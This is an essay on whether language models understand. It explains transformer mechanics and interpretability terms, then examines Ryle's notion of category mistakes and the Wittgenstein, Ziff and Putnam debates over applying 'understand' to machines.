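# Mechanistic explanation, attributions of understanding and the category-mistake objection in the case of language models

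## What does it mean to explain a language model mechanically, and to say that it understands?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. With further training, it can answer questions and hold a conversation, as assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude do. It answers using billions of numbers set during training, rather than rules that someone wrote. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability ("interpretability" for short) try to work out what those numbers do. Their results have become part of an older philosophical dispute about whether a machine can understand anything. Some people think that once the computation has been explained, there is nothing left for the word "understanding" to refer to. Others think that researchers have found understanding inside the models. Still others think that applying the word to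 a machine, or to its parts, is a category mistake, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's term for treating something as belonging to one logical type when it belongs to another.

### One answer, two descriptions

In 2022 Google presented PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and showed it explaining jokes. Vice printed one example in *Google is teaching AI to explain your jokes to you*. The prompt contained a question about the difference between a zebra and an umbrella, followed by the answer that one is a striped animal related to horses and the other is a device for keeping off the rain. PaLM's output classed this as an "anti-joke" because the answer is obvious and the listener was expecting a funny one. The Next Web (2022) reported that Google's researchers had written the test jokes themselves. PaLM could therefore hardly have copied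 a ready-made explanation from the web, though the jokes shared premises such as wordplay and reversed expectations with existing ones.

We can describe what happened in two ways. One is that the program split the prompt into pieces, turned the pieces into lists of numbers, combined those lists with its stored parameters to calculate a probability for every piece of text that might come next, picked one, and repeated the procedure until the explanation was complete. The other is that PaLM understood the joke: it saw that a listener expects a punchline and that the humour lies in not getting one.

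The computational description and the description in terms of understanding do not contradict each other merely because the first leaves out listeners and expectations and the second leaves out numbers. They conflict only if we add a premise, for instance that a thing which only computes does not understand. Much of the dispute is about such premises, which people often leave unstated.

### How a language model produces text

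A model works on tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The parts don't always follow a word's grammatical divisions. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces the pieces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291.

In the main phase of training, pretraining, the model receives stretches of text and has to assign a probability to each token that could come next, given the tokens so far:

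P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Given "To be or not to", a trained model might assign the highest probability to "be" as the next token (an example from Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026). During training, whenever the model gives the actual next token a low probability, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over a corpus that often runs to trillions of words. To write, the program picks a probable token, appends it, and runs again on the longer text.

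The network that does the predicting is a transformer, the dominant design for language models. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers that is at first the same whatever the surrounding text. A stack of layers then revises the vectors in the light of context. Within a layer, a step named attention adds to each token's vector a weighted mix of information from other tokens. Keller and Eisenmann's example is "bat", whose vector may start out with traces of both the animal and the sports equipment and lose the animal ones if "baseball" occurs earlier. A further step, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms each vector separately. If h stands for the vectors that enter a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step, the layer computes

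h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each component adds its output to a running sum, so the final vectors equal the initial ones plus all the components' outputs. Researchers can therefore ask what each component contributed. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability, that this additive structure is a large part of why transformers are suited to being analyzed part by part. A last step converts the final vectors into probabilities over the whole vocabulary.

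Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example prompts with good responses and by adjusting it towards the outputs that human raters prefer. For "reasoning" models, they add training in which the model produces intermediate tokens before it answers. An assistant still emits one token at a time, but its training rewarded more than predicting the next word.

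### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

The outline above applies to transformers in general. A network with random parameters produces gibberish, but it has the same layers and does the same kind of arithmetic as one that explains jokes. So the outline does not yet explain why PaLM wrote what it did about the zebra.

Philosophers of science have an account of explanation that fits language models fairly well. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to an end condition. Their standard example is the passage of a signal between nerve cells. One neuron releases neurotransmitter molecules, which diffuse across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the next neuron and change its electrical state. The molecules and receptors are entities,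 diffusing and binding are activities, and the organisation matters because diffusion works only if the cells lie close together. An explanation of this kind should have no gaps. If A leads to B and B leads to C, but nobody can name the activity that takes B to C, the explanation is incomplete.

The definition does not require levers or cogs, and Machamer and colleagues warn against equating mechanisms with push-pull systems. They confine their claims to neurobiology and molecular biology, however, and leave open whether cognitive mechanisms fit the definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, mechanists have mostly described how working scientists use the term rather than tried to give strict necessary and sufficient conditions for it. Millière and Buckner extend the term to neural networks, where the phenomenon is the network's behaviour on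 some task and the mechanism is the part of the network causally responsible for it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers looking for such mechanisms already know every parameter, can repeat any run exactly and can alter any number at any point, but still do not understand the system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe this using three levels that the vision scientist David Marr distinguished: what problem a system solves and why, what procedure and representations it uses, and what physical process carries the procedure out. For a language model, the physical process is known but the procedure mostly is not. An explanation of the procedure also has to reproduce the model's outputs by going through the same steps as the model.

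An example introduces the vocabulary. A competent model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", even though the singular "cabinet" is closer to the verb.

- A *feature* is a direction in the network's activations (the numbers it computes while running) that responds to one property or entity, here perhaps the plural number of the subject. Researchers prefer directions to single artificial neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.
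- A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as plural, from the activations. Success shows that the information is there. It does not show that the model uses it, and failure does not show that the information is missing.
- An *intervention* is a deliberate change to the activations, made to see how the output changes. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which erasing information about number impaired a model's verb agreement, which is good evidence that the model had been using it.
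- A *circuit* is the subset of the network that is causally responsible for its behaviour on a task. Ideally the behaviour fails when researchers disable the circuit and survives when they disable everything else.

That ideal is hard to reach. Barez and colleagues note that many behaviours run along several redundant routes, so a circuit may be real and still be only one of several mechanisms. They also note that most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, not a whole answer. For an answer as long as an explanation of a joke, researchers have at best a partial account of the mechanism, although people arguing about understanding often write as if the full mechanism were known.

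### Three senses of "understand"

People use "understand" for achievements that usually go together in a human being and can come apart.

One kind of understanding is knowing what a sentence means. A speaker of English understands "the ball hit me" but may not understand its Finnish translation. Philosophers disagree about what this kind of understanding requires, and some think it depends on the history of a word and the community that uses it.

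Another kind of understanding is grasping how the facts of a subject connect. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that to understand is to see how things "hang together", which makes understanding a matter of degree. A student can know what every sentence in a chapter on gravity means without seeing that the same law governs the falling apple and the orbiting moon.

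Understanding can also mean being able to go on correctly. This sense comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use. Others have concluded from this idea that someone understands "bottle" if they can use the word appropriately in different contexts. A child who can do long division with any new pair of numbers understands it in this sense, but may have no idea why the procedure works.

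PaLM's answer about the zebra looks like understanding in all three senses, but one good answer is weak evidence for the ability to go on. Testing that ability requires neighbouring cases. In *Pun Unintended*, Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025) tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on puns and on near-copies with the pun removed. On a set of newly collected puns, the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o, reached an F1 score of about 87 out of 100 (F1 penalises both missed puns and false alarms). Yet small changes could mislead it, as when "ukulele" replaced "attention", the word that carried the double meaning. An older and smaller model, RoBERTa, scored 92.5 on puns like those it had trained on and 64.0 on the new ones. Zangari and Marcuzzo suggest that models rely on familiar sentence patterns, such as jokes that begin "Old" and continue "never die". Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested,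 but comparing neighbouring cases is still the right way to test for understanding in the sense of being able to go on.

It is less clear what we can infer from such failures about the other senses of "understand". *Who's Laughing Now?* (2025), an overview of research on computational humour, reports that models have particular trouble with puns that depend on sound, because they lack phonetic knowledge. A person who had learned English entirely from print might miss the same puns, but we would not conclude that the person didn't know what the sentences meant.

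People also disagree about what understanding consists in, whichever sense is at issue. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measurements, and EQUATION computes d = ½gt², which ignores air friction. On a certain test, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION 76%. On an *ability-based* account, where understanding consists in performance, LOOK-UP seems to understand better. On a *model-based* account, where understanding consists in having the right internal structure, EQUATION understands better because it represents how distance depends on time. LOOK-UP fails on times missing from its table, so a defender of the ability-based account can also prefer EQUATION, but for a different reason. On that account, success on new cases constitutes understanding, whereas on the model-based account it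 is a sign of understanding. Interpretability can therefore supply direct evidence of understanding on a model-based account, but only indirect evidence on an ability-based one.

Chen and colleagues report that philosophers disagree over whether understanding requires consciousness. In their example, someone who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth can still gain something from seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn, and perhaps only a being with experiences can gain it. But a system could satisfy any of the three senses of understanding above, as stated, even if we haven't settled whether it has experiences. Only someone who makes experience a condition of understanding has to settle that question first.

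### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The first claim is that mechanism excludes understanding. Keller and Eisenmann quote the ethicist David Leslie, who says that language models "stitch together vectorized symbol strings based on the probabilities of their co-occurrence" and so lack basic capacities for semantics. This can mean that the particular mechanism is too shallow, something like word-counting on a huge scale. It can also mean, much more strongly, that no system whose behaviour has a complete mechanistic explanation understands anything. Examining a model's internal workings could refute the weaker version, which does not follow from the training objective alone. Millière and Buckner call inferring it from the objective the "redescription fallacy", because this mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Keller and Eisenmann make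 the same point with evolution, whose simple "objectives" of survival and reproduction gave rise to territorial defence and social bonds. The stronger version needs a philosophical argument, and no discovery about a particular circuit could refute it.

The directly opposing claim is that mechanism reveals understanding. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that understanding is "seeing connections" and argue that features and circuits register connections between different descriptions of one thing, between facts, and between facts and the principle that unites them. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, holds that a system understands a property of something when it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities and supports reliable prediction. He thinks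 that current systems often meet this standard, but that their understanding is "fractured" and falls short of the scientific ideal. Both arguments need a bridge principle, a premise about which facts about a system's workings or behaviour count as understanding. A circuit diagram does not contain such a premise. Leslie's argument also needs a bridge principle, but an opposite one.

The remaining claim is that the word "understand" does not apply to machines at all. Keller and Eisenmann describe a belief, common among researchers, that models differ so fundamentally from people that any attribution of human properties to them is misguided. In practice, this claim and the exclusion claim often lead to the same advice, that one should not say that PaLM understood the joke. The label "deflationist" covers both, since it means anyone who denies that mental attributions to language models are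 ever apt. An "inflationist" holds that at least some are. But if mechanism excludes understanding, then "PaLM understood the joke" is false and "PaLM failed to understand the joke" is true. If the word does not apply, both sentences are category mistakes, like saying that a prime number is asleep or that it is awake. A critic who holds that the word does not apply cannot cite the ukulele pun as evidence that GPT-4o lacks understanding, because on this view no performance could count as evidence either way.

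## What is a category mistake?

A critic who says the word "understand" does not apply to machines has to explain what goes wrong when someone applies it. The usual name for the error, "category mistake", comes from Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949), which explains it mainly through stories.

### Ryle's examples

A foreigner visits Oxford. His guides show him colleges, libraries, playing fields, museums, laboratories and offices, and he then asks where the university is. He has assumed that "the university" names another institution alongside Christ Church and the Bodleian Library. The university is just the way those institutions fit together, so once he has seen them and understood how they do, there is nothing else to visit.

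A child watches an army division march past. Someone points out the battalions, batteries and squadrons, and the child asks when the division is coming. The child takes the division for another unit of the same sort, but the division consists of those units.

In an example from Ryle, a foreigner at his first cricket match learns what the bowlers, batsmen, fielders, umpires and scorers do, then remarks that nobody is left to supply the famous team spirit. He mistakes team spirit for another job on the field. Ryle answers that it is, roughly, the keenness with which the players do their jobs. A man who bowls keenly is doing one thing, not two, even though showing team spirit is not the same as bowling.

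In Ryle's examples, there is a university if the colleges and laboratories exist and work together in the right way, but eleven men can bowl and field according to the rules and show no team spirit. Comparing understanding to the university therefore suggests that the right parts, properly organised, are enough, while comparing it to team spirit suggests that a system could carry out every step and still lack understanding because of how it carries them out. Ryle's examples don't settle which comparison is better.

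Ryle was more interested in people who use a word correctly until they start to theorise. John Doe can talk sensibly about the Average Taxpayer. But if he thinks of the Average Taxpayer as a fellow citizen, he will wonder why they never meet and end up imagining "a ghost who is everywhere yet nowhere". Ryle thought that philosophers had made the same mistake about the mind.

### The ghost in the machine

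Ryle attacked a doctrine that he traced chiefly to René Descartes. According to it, each person has a body, which occupies space, obeys mechanical laws and can be observed by anyone. Each person also has a mind, which is not in space, does not obey mechanical laws and can be observed only by that person. Ryle called this "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine".

Ryle also offered an explanation of how Descartes arrived at it. Galileo had shown that mechanics could cover everything in space. As a scientist Descartes accepted this, but as a religious and moral man he could not accept that people differ from clockwork only in complexity. He reasoned that if words such as "think" and "decide" do not stand for mechanical processes, they must stand for non-mechanical ones. He therefore kept the mechanical framework of things, states, causes and effects, and added a second, non-mechanical set of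 items to it. Ryle called the result a "paramechanical hypothesis", in which the mind is a second engine that drives the bodily one but that nobody can see, weigh or take apart.

Ryle treats the old puzzle of how a mind outside space can move a tongue as a symptom of the category mistake, since the puzzle arises only if willing causes movement the way a push does. A dualist could reply that this is an unsolved problem, not a misuse of words. Ryle's other argument is harder to answer. Teachers could tell clever pupils from dull ones long before anyone proposed hidden non-mechanical causes. If cleverness consisted in such a cause, they could never have done so, because nobody can observe it in another person. People therefore cannot have learned to use the word "clever" by reference to a hidden cause.

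The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* takes Ryle to object to the supposed mental causes mainly because they are hidden, and not just because they are immaterial. If so, his argument also counts against identifying someone's understanding with computations or brain events that other people know nothing about. The entry compares this error to treating a railway ticket, which entitles a passenger to travel, as if it moved the train like the pistons. Many philosophers of mind reject this part of Ryle's argument. Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role between stimulus and behaviour, treat understanding as an inner cause. They can reply that people often recognise a cause by its effects before they know what it is, as doctors recognised cholera before anyone had seen the bacterium.

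### Why mental and physical processes do not make one list

Ryle accepts that there are mental processes, such as doing long division and making a joke. But he claims that "there occur mental processes" is a different sort of statement from "there occur physical processes", so joining the two with "and" or "or" produces nonsense. He gives the example of the tide, hopes and the average age of death, which may all be rising. It would be a poor joke to say that three things are rising, because "rising" has a different sense in each case. Ryle thinks that "exist" also changes its sense in this way. The philosopher Michael Kremer explained on Philosophy Talk's *Gilbert Ryle and the Map of the Mind* (2025) that for Ryle the mind is a thing, but not in the same sense as the brain.

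Suppose a girl does long division on paper. She moves a pencil and works out a sum, but it would be odd to list these as two separate activities. If the two descriptions do not belong on one list, we cannot ask which of them to remove. That is why Ryle says that materialists, who reduce minds to bodies, and idealists, who reduce bodies to minds, are both answering "an improper question".

### Can we test for a category mistake?

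Ryle tests whether two terms belong to the same category by asking whether we can join them in one sentence without absurdity. A shopper may say that she bought a left-hand glove and a right-hand glove, but not that she bought a left-hand glove, a right-hand glove and a pair of gloves. Ryle finds the same absurdity in an old joke, "She came home in a flood of tears and a sedan-chair".

Neither example shows as much as he needs. The sentence about gloves goes wrong because it counts the same gloves twice, and it would be true if the shopper had come home with four. "He ate the crust, the filling and the pie" has the same fault, yet crusts and pies are both food. The sedan-chair joke depends on two senses of "in", and an ambiguous word can produce that effect without any difference of category, as in "The cheddar and the knife are equally sharp", which is about two ordinary objects. Some sentences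 also seem to cross categories but sound fine. *Category Mistakes*, Ofra Magidor's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example "The book on the shelf is verbose", where a physical copy is on the shelf but the text is verbose.

Ryle had proposed a different test eleven years earlier, in *Categories* (1938). The test uses a sentence with a gap in it, such as "… is in bed". "Saturday is in bed" is grammatical but absurd, by which Ryle means that it is neither true nor false. Two terms belong to different categories if there is some gap where one makes sense and the other is absurd.

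The philosopher J. J. C. Smart objected in 1953 that Ryle's criterion for categories yields far too many of them. "The seat of the chair is hard" makes sense, but Smart held that "The seat of the table is hard" does not, so chairs and tables would belong to different categories. That example is disputable, but Magidor points to others in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Category Mistakes*. Hebrew has a verb for picking grapes that sounds wrong with any other fruit, so grapes and figs would belong to different categories. Ryle ended his paper with the question "But what are the tests of absurdity?" and left it unanswered.

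The examples from 1938 and 1949 also differ. "Saturday is in bed" applies an unsuitable predicate to a subject. The visitor to Oxford may say only sensible things about the university's age and fame, but he mistakenly counts it as a further item. "Besides its circuits, the model contains its understanding" would be a mistake like the visitor's, whereas "The model understands the joke", if it is a category mistake, is like the one about Saturday. Showing that understanding is not an extra component therefore does not show that it is absurd to say that a model understands.

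Malik (2021), in *Criteria for Identifying Category Mistakes*, offers a test for unsuitable predicates. He groups predicates into families, such as colours or shapes. A sentence of the form "S is P" then indicates a category mistake if and only if

¬◊(S is P) and ¬◊(S is P′) for every other P′ in the family,

where ¬◊ means "it is not possible that". "Whales are fish" is not a category mistake, because another predicate in the family, "mammals", is true of whales. "Circles are square" cannot be true, but circles do have a shape, so it is merely an impossible falsehood. "Nixon is a square", taken literally, is a category mistake because no geometrical shape could be true of him.

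This separates category mistakes from falsehoods more clearly than Ryle did, but it still relies on prior judgments about which predicates form a family and what is possible. If the family is "understands", "misunderstands" and "is baffled by", the answer depends on whether any of these could be true of a machine, which is what people disagree about.

### Why do such sentences sound wrong?

Magidor reports that category mistakes have no agreed definition. Most recent work is instead about why a sentence like "The number two is green" sounds so odd. The answer determines what someone who alleges a category mistake is accusing the speaker of.

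Noam Chomsky proposed in 1965 that category mistakes are ungrammatical. On his account, "admire" requires an animate subject, so "Sincerity admires the boy" breaks a rule of syntax. But "The thing I am thinking about is green" sounds fine if the thing is a pen and wrong if it is the number two, although the grammar is the same. A critic who took this line about "The model understands the joke" would be making an implausible claim about English syntax.

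Most of Ryle's contemporaries thought that category mistakes were meaningless, and most linguists still seem to think so. This would give the critic the strongest position, since nothing could be evidence for a meaningless sentence. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine dismissed the view as "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". The view also makes it hard to explain reports of what people dream or believe. "Jane dreamt that her toothbrush is pregnant" makes sense, and it is hard to see how it could if "her toothbrush is pregnant" does not. Similarly, a critic who says that many users wrongly believe that chatbots understand them must describe that belief with the supposedly meaningless sentence. The critic could reply that these sentences have a meaning but express no definite claim when someone uses them, but then it is unclear what the users believe.

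Another proposal is that the sentences do make a claim, which is neither true nor false. The critic can then describe what users believe and add that neither "the model understands" nor "the model does not understand" is true. The price is a problem in logic that Timothy Williamson set out in 1994. We ordinarily accept two principles:

The proposition that p is true if and only if p.

The proposition that p is false if and only if not p.

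Suppose the proposition that p is neither true nor false. Since it is not true, it is not the case that p. Since it is not false, it is not the case that not-p. This is a contradiction, so anyone who defends this proposal has to give up at least one of the principles. Some philosophers think we have to do that anyway because of paradoxes such as "This sentence is false".

One could also say that category mistakes sound odd because they are so plainly false that nobody has a reason to utter them. But "2 + 2 = 5" is plainly false and does not sound odd in the same way. "The number two isn't green" does sound odd in that way, even though it is plainly true on this approach. A critic who took this approach would also have to say that "The model understands the joke" is obviously false, when well-informed people disagree about it.

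Magidor's own account relies on presupposition, something a speaker takes for granted in saying something else. "George stopped smoking" presupposes that George used to smoke, and so does "George didn't stop smoking". Similarly, "is green" presupposes that its subject has a colour. This explains why "The number two isn't green" sounds as bad as "The number two is green", and why "If numbers have colours, then the number two is green" does not. Magidor acknowledges that the account does not explain what distinguishes category mistakes from other failed presuppositions, such as saying that George stopped smoking when he never smoked.

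Magidor thinks that "is green" presupposes something more specific about its subject than that it belongs to a certain type, such as concrete objects. A philosopher can say that afterimages have colours as well as concrete objects, and go on, "This afterimage, for example, is green". This doesn't sound absurd, even though an afterimage is not a concrete object. If Magidor is right, a critic has to name the property that "understands" presupposes and show that machines lack it, rather than just say that machines are the wrong type of thing.

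In some versions of the account, the oddness depends on what the people in the conversation take for granted. "The priest is pregnant" sounds absurd to people who assume that all priests are men, but not to people who know that some churches ordain women. A listener's strong feeling that "The model understands the joke" is absurd might likewise reflect the listener's assumptions more than facts about the model.

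### False or ill-typed?

When we call an attribution of understanding false, we treat it as a claim that can be tested with evidence, such as how the system does on new cases or how it arrives at its answers. Calling it a category mistake means saying that such evidence is irrelevant. A visitor to Oxford who believes that the university has a medical school on a certain street can check by going there. But if he believes that the university is itself a building, seeing more buildings will not help him, and someone has to explain what "university" means.

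On Magidor's account, however, evidence about whether a model meets the presupposition is relevant, though evidence about how well it performs may not be. So a critic who alleges a category mistake can decline to discuss test scores, but must still explain why no score would matter.

Many people who flatly deny that language models understand mean that the claim is false, not that it is a category mistake. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two opposite errors. One is to take fluent output as proof of human-like understanding. The other is to take next-token prediction and the lack of a body as proof that a model has no access to meaning. Both sides cite evidence, so both treat the attribution of understanding as something that could be true or false. The paper does the same when it concludes that current models have substantial "functional understanding in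 bounded domains" but not the experiential kind.

### Using the university example in both directions

Suppose someone studies a language model component by component, learns what the attention steps and the MLPs do, and then asks which part does the understanding. She is making the visitor's mistake. Suppose someone else finds only additions and multiplications in the same components and concludes that the model understands nothing. He is like a visitor who sees only colleges, libraries and laboratories and reports that Oxford has no university. Both expect understanding, if there is any, to be one of the components. Ryle rejected both attitudes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sums up in the battle cries "Nothing but …" and "Something else as Well …".

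None of this shows that the model understands. A town can have a library, laboratories and lecture halls but no university, because nothing connects them in the right way. The man who denies understanding can therefore make a better argument, that the model's parts are not organised as understanding requires. This is an ordinary claim about how the model works, and evidence can bear on it once he has said what organisation would be enough. The woman who looks for understanding can also improve her position by saying, with Beckmann and Queloz, that circuits register the connections in which understanding consists. The university example is no objection to that claim, though saying that a single circuit understands may be what Bennett and Hacker call the mereological fallacy, ascribing to a part what can only be said of the whole.

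Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, applies Ryle's university example to the phrase "the AI". A chatbot's replies may come from a model, a retrieval system, a database, a scheduler and a cloud service working together, but people refer to them all as a single agent with a pronoun. Khadangi suggests that the unity may belong mainly to the interface. He is writing about consciousness, but we can equally ask what is supposed to do the understanding. The example gives him limited support, because Ryle's visitor was wrong about what sort of thing the university is but right that Oxford has one, and its parts are at least as varied as a database and a scheduler. Khadangi needs a further argument that the parts of a chatbot service are too loosely connected to form one thing that could understand.

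## Is it a category mistake to say that a machine understands?

Suppose we have settled what we are talking about, say one chatbot together with everything it needs to run. A critic can still object that a machine is the wrong sort of thing to understand anything. Philosophers made this objection long before there were language models, usually about robots that nobody had built. Combining what several of them have said gives the following argument:

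1. People learned to use "understand" for human beings and for creatures that behave like them.
2. Used in that way, the word presupposes that its subject has purposes of its own, so that it can matter to the subject whether it gets something right.
3. Where the presupposition fails, "It does not understand" is as out of place as "It understands", just as "not green" is as out of place as "green" for a number.
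4. A machine has no purposes except those of the people who make and use it.
5. So it is a category mistake to say that a machine understands, however well it performs.

Premise 3 makes this a category-mistake objection. Without it, the argument supports only the conclusion that saying machines understand is false, not that it is absurd. Premise 1 is mostly a historical claim, which rules out little by itself. People presumably said that birds fly before they said it of anything they had built, but it is no mistake to say that aeroplanes fly. The argument therefore depends mostly on premises 2 and 4.

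### Wittgenstein and "what behaves like a human being"

Premise 1 comes from Wittgenstein. According to §281 of his *Philosophical Investigations*, we can call a thing sighted or blind, hearing or deaf, conscious or unconscious only if it is a living human being or "resembles (behaves like)" one. A stone, for example, is neither sighted nor blind.

That remark is about sensation and consciousness. In §360 Wittgenstein turns to thinking. Someone protests that a machine surely cannot think, and Wittgenstein denies that this is an empirical statement. He writes that we say something thinks only if it is a human being or like one. He had been blunter in the Blue Book, notes he dictated to students in the 1930s. *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* (2010), which defends the view that only living things have minds, quotes his comment that "A machine thinks" seems "somehow nonsensical", as if we had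 asked whether the number 3 has a colour. Livengood and Sytsma, in *Empirical Investigations*, quote another passage from the same notes, which compares "Could a machine think?" with "Can a machine have toothache?"

Some of Wittgenstein's other remarks are less helpful to the critic. In §359 he asks whether the human body is itself such a machine, and answers that it comes as close as possible to being one. In §360 he adds that we say of dolls, and no doubt of ghosts, that they think, though neither is alive. The critic can reply that these uses are secondary, borrowed from the human case for games and stories, which is how §282 describes talk of a doll's pain. The critic could then say the same of talk about a model's understanding. But a child who says her doll is thinking is playing and doesn't expect an answer from it, whereas someone who asks a model whether a contract clause applies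 to her may act on the answer.

The philosopher Peter Hacker turns Wittgenstein's remarks into a general thesis in *Men, minds and machines* (1990). He holds that a wide range of expressions apply "literally or primarily" only to human beings and to creatures that behave like them. This wording leaves some room, because if "understand" applies primarily to human beings, it might still apply truly to other things.

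A lot then depends on what counts as behaving like a human being. Oswald Hanfling, a commentator on Wittgenstein discussed in *Why Life is Necessary for Mind*, thinks that a machine could qualify. He imagines Edward, an artificial person who has a job and colleagues for years before revealing that he is artificial. Hanfling doubts that we would take back everything we had said about Edward's feelings. *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* counters that we might well take some of it back once Edward had shown us how easily he can be taken apart. On this view, an android's smile only imitates an expression of pleasure, however exact the imitation.

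A language model is much less like a person than Edward is. It has no face and does not flinch, so it lacks nearly all the behaviour that makes us think someone is in pain. Understanding a question is different. A teacher checks whether a pupil has understood by asking for an explanation in other words, a fresh example or the next step, and a model can often supply all of these in writing. Wittgenstein's proviso therefore seems to allow us to apply some mental words to language models but not others.

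### Must a thing be alive to understand?

In "The Feelings of Robots", an essay from the late 1950s, Paul Ziff argued that robots are mechanisms, not organisms, and that only living creatures can literally have feelings. He considered "the robot feels tired" a contradiction, because "robot" refers to something that is not alive and "feels tired" applies only to living creatures. He also held that a robot may calculate but does not literally reason, and that it may utter an apology but cannot actually apologize.

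J. J. C. Smart replied in a two-page note, *Professor Ziff on robots* (1958). Okamoto (2018), in *"The Feeling of Robots" Debate*, points out that Ziff's argument does not depend on any particular technology, so progress in AI cannot by itself refute it. For the same reason, Ziff could not have supported it by citing the failings of any actual machine.

In *Robots*, Hilary Putnam (1964) answered a related argument that he heard from Ziff in conversation. Suppose that something in a garden looks and grows like a flower, but we take it apart and find gears and vacuum tubes. We would call it a clever mechanism, not an unusual plant. The argument concludes that structure decides whether a thing is alive, however it behaves, and that a robot cannot be conscious because only living things can be.

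Putnam asks us to imagine two androids with the same psychology, designed for the same purpose and programmed to the same extent. One is made of something soft like protoplasm and the other of hardware. On Ziff's rule, we might have to call the soft one a conscious living thing and the hard one a mere machine. Putnam could not believe that the meaning of "alive" requires this. He suggests that we naturally classify plants by structure because they do very little. With animals we also consider how their behaviour is organised, and for a robot the two criteria conflict. That would explain why some people find it obvious that a robot is a machine and others find it obvious that it is a form of artificial life.

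He also argues that if "conscious robot" were a contradiction, we could not imagine one, just as we cannot imagine a married bachelor, yet readers of science fiction routinely imagine conscious robots. This argument is weaker, since people have also thought they were imagining squaring the circle. But it counts somewhat against Ziff, who claimed to report a rule that English speakers already follow.

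*Why Life is Necessary for Mind* gives a better argument for Ziff's view. Wittgenstein had remarked that pain seems to get a foothold with a wriggling fly but not with a stone. It gets no foothold with a wriggling, battery-powered toy beetle once we know what the toy is, so movement alone isn't enough. According to *Why Life is Necessary for Mind*, the fly's movements are attempts at something because it has food to find and threats to avoid. A machine's movements serve its makers' ends. This is premise 4, and it doesn't rule out a mind just because something is artificial. A human organism that scientists grew from synthetic cells would have needs of its own and would therefore count as having a mind.

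The hardest case for this position comes from the philosopher William Lycan. A virus attacks Henrietta's nervous system, and surgeons replace her neurons with microchips until none are left. She writes poetry and describes her experiences exactly as before. *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* allows that she might still count as a living thing while the rest of her body is organic. But it concludes that if surgeons replace the rest of her too, the resulting android would no longer have a genuine interest in food, friends or death, and its reports of human feelings would be out of date.

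One can find this plausible for hunger and still doubt it for understanding. Suppose Henrietta was a mathematician, and after the last operation she can still find the gap in a student's proof, explain why it matters and repair it. If she no longer understands the proof, that must be because she no longer eats or breathes, but it is hard to see why understanding a proof would require either.

Jay Rosenberg connected understanding with needs in a more promising way. He discussed ELIZA, a 1960s program that picked key words out of a user's sentences and built a therapist's questions around them. He agreed that ELIZA did not understand, but thought the main problem was that it did not and could not care. A human therapist asks a question to achieve something, and we need to know that purpose to know what the therapist is doing. This supports premise 2 without mentioning cells or metabolism.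 Rosenberg thought that machines might one day have interests of their own, so in his view premise 4 was true of the computers he knew but not of machines in general.

Lycan and Daniel Dennett both argue that getting its purposes from designers does not prevent a machine from having purposes of its own. Human purposes came from evolution, and a machine that learns from what happens to it depends less and less on what its designers had in mind. *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* replies that such a machine still has no concerns for its learning to serve. A probe on Mars, for example, looks for the features that interest its makers. The reply is persuasive about the probe, but as a general principle it assumes the point at issue, that goals people put into a machine could never become its own.

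Wittgenstein might not have wanted so much to depend on being alive. Friedland's (2005) *Wittgenstein and the Aesthetic Robot's Handicap* takes as an epigraph Wittgenstein's remark that the concept of a living being is "as indeterminate as that of a language". But indeterminate concepts still have clear cases, and a server running a chatbot is clearly not alive. If understanding requires life, the chatbot does not understand, even if it is unclear whether viruses are alive.

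### Versions aimed at language models

Some critics of loose talk about language models make the narrower charge that it confuses facts about text with facts about the world. Given "The capital of Australia is", a model assigns a high probability to "Canberra". Knowing that "Canberra" tends to follow those words is knowing something about English texts, which is different from knowing that Canberra is the capital. Treating the two as the same piece of knowledge would be a category mistake. But a system could have both, since it might produce its answer by calculating the next word and still know that Canberra is the capital.

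A careful critic therefore limits the category-mistake charge to the bare network, which assigns probabilities and does not assert anything. The same critic can accept that it makes sense to attribute beliefs to the assistant that developers build around the network, but argue that the attribution is false for a simple question-answering program, because it cannot check its words against anything outside the conversation. This argument weakens as developers give assistants the means to look things up, examine images, act on the results and correct themselves.

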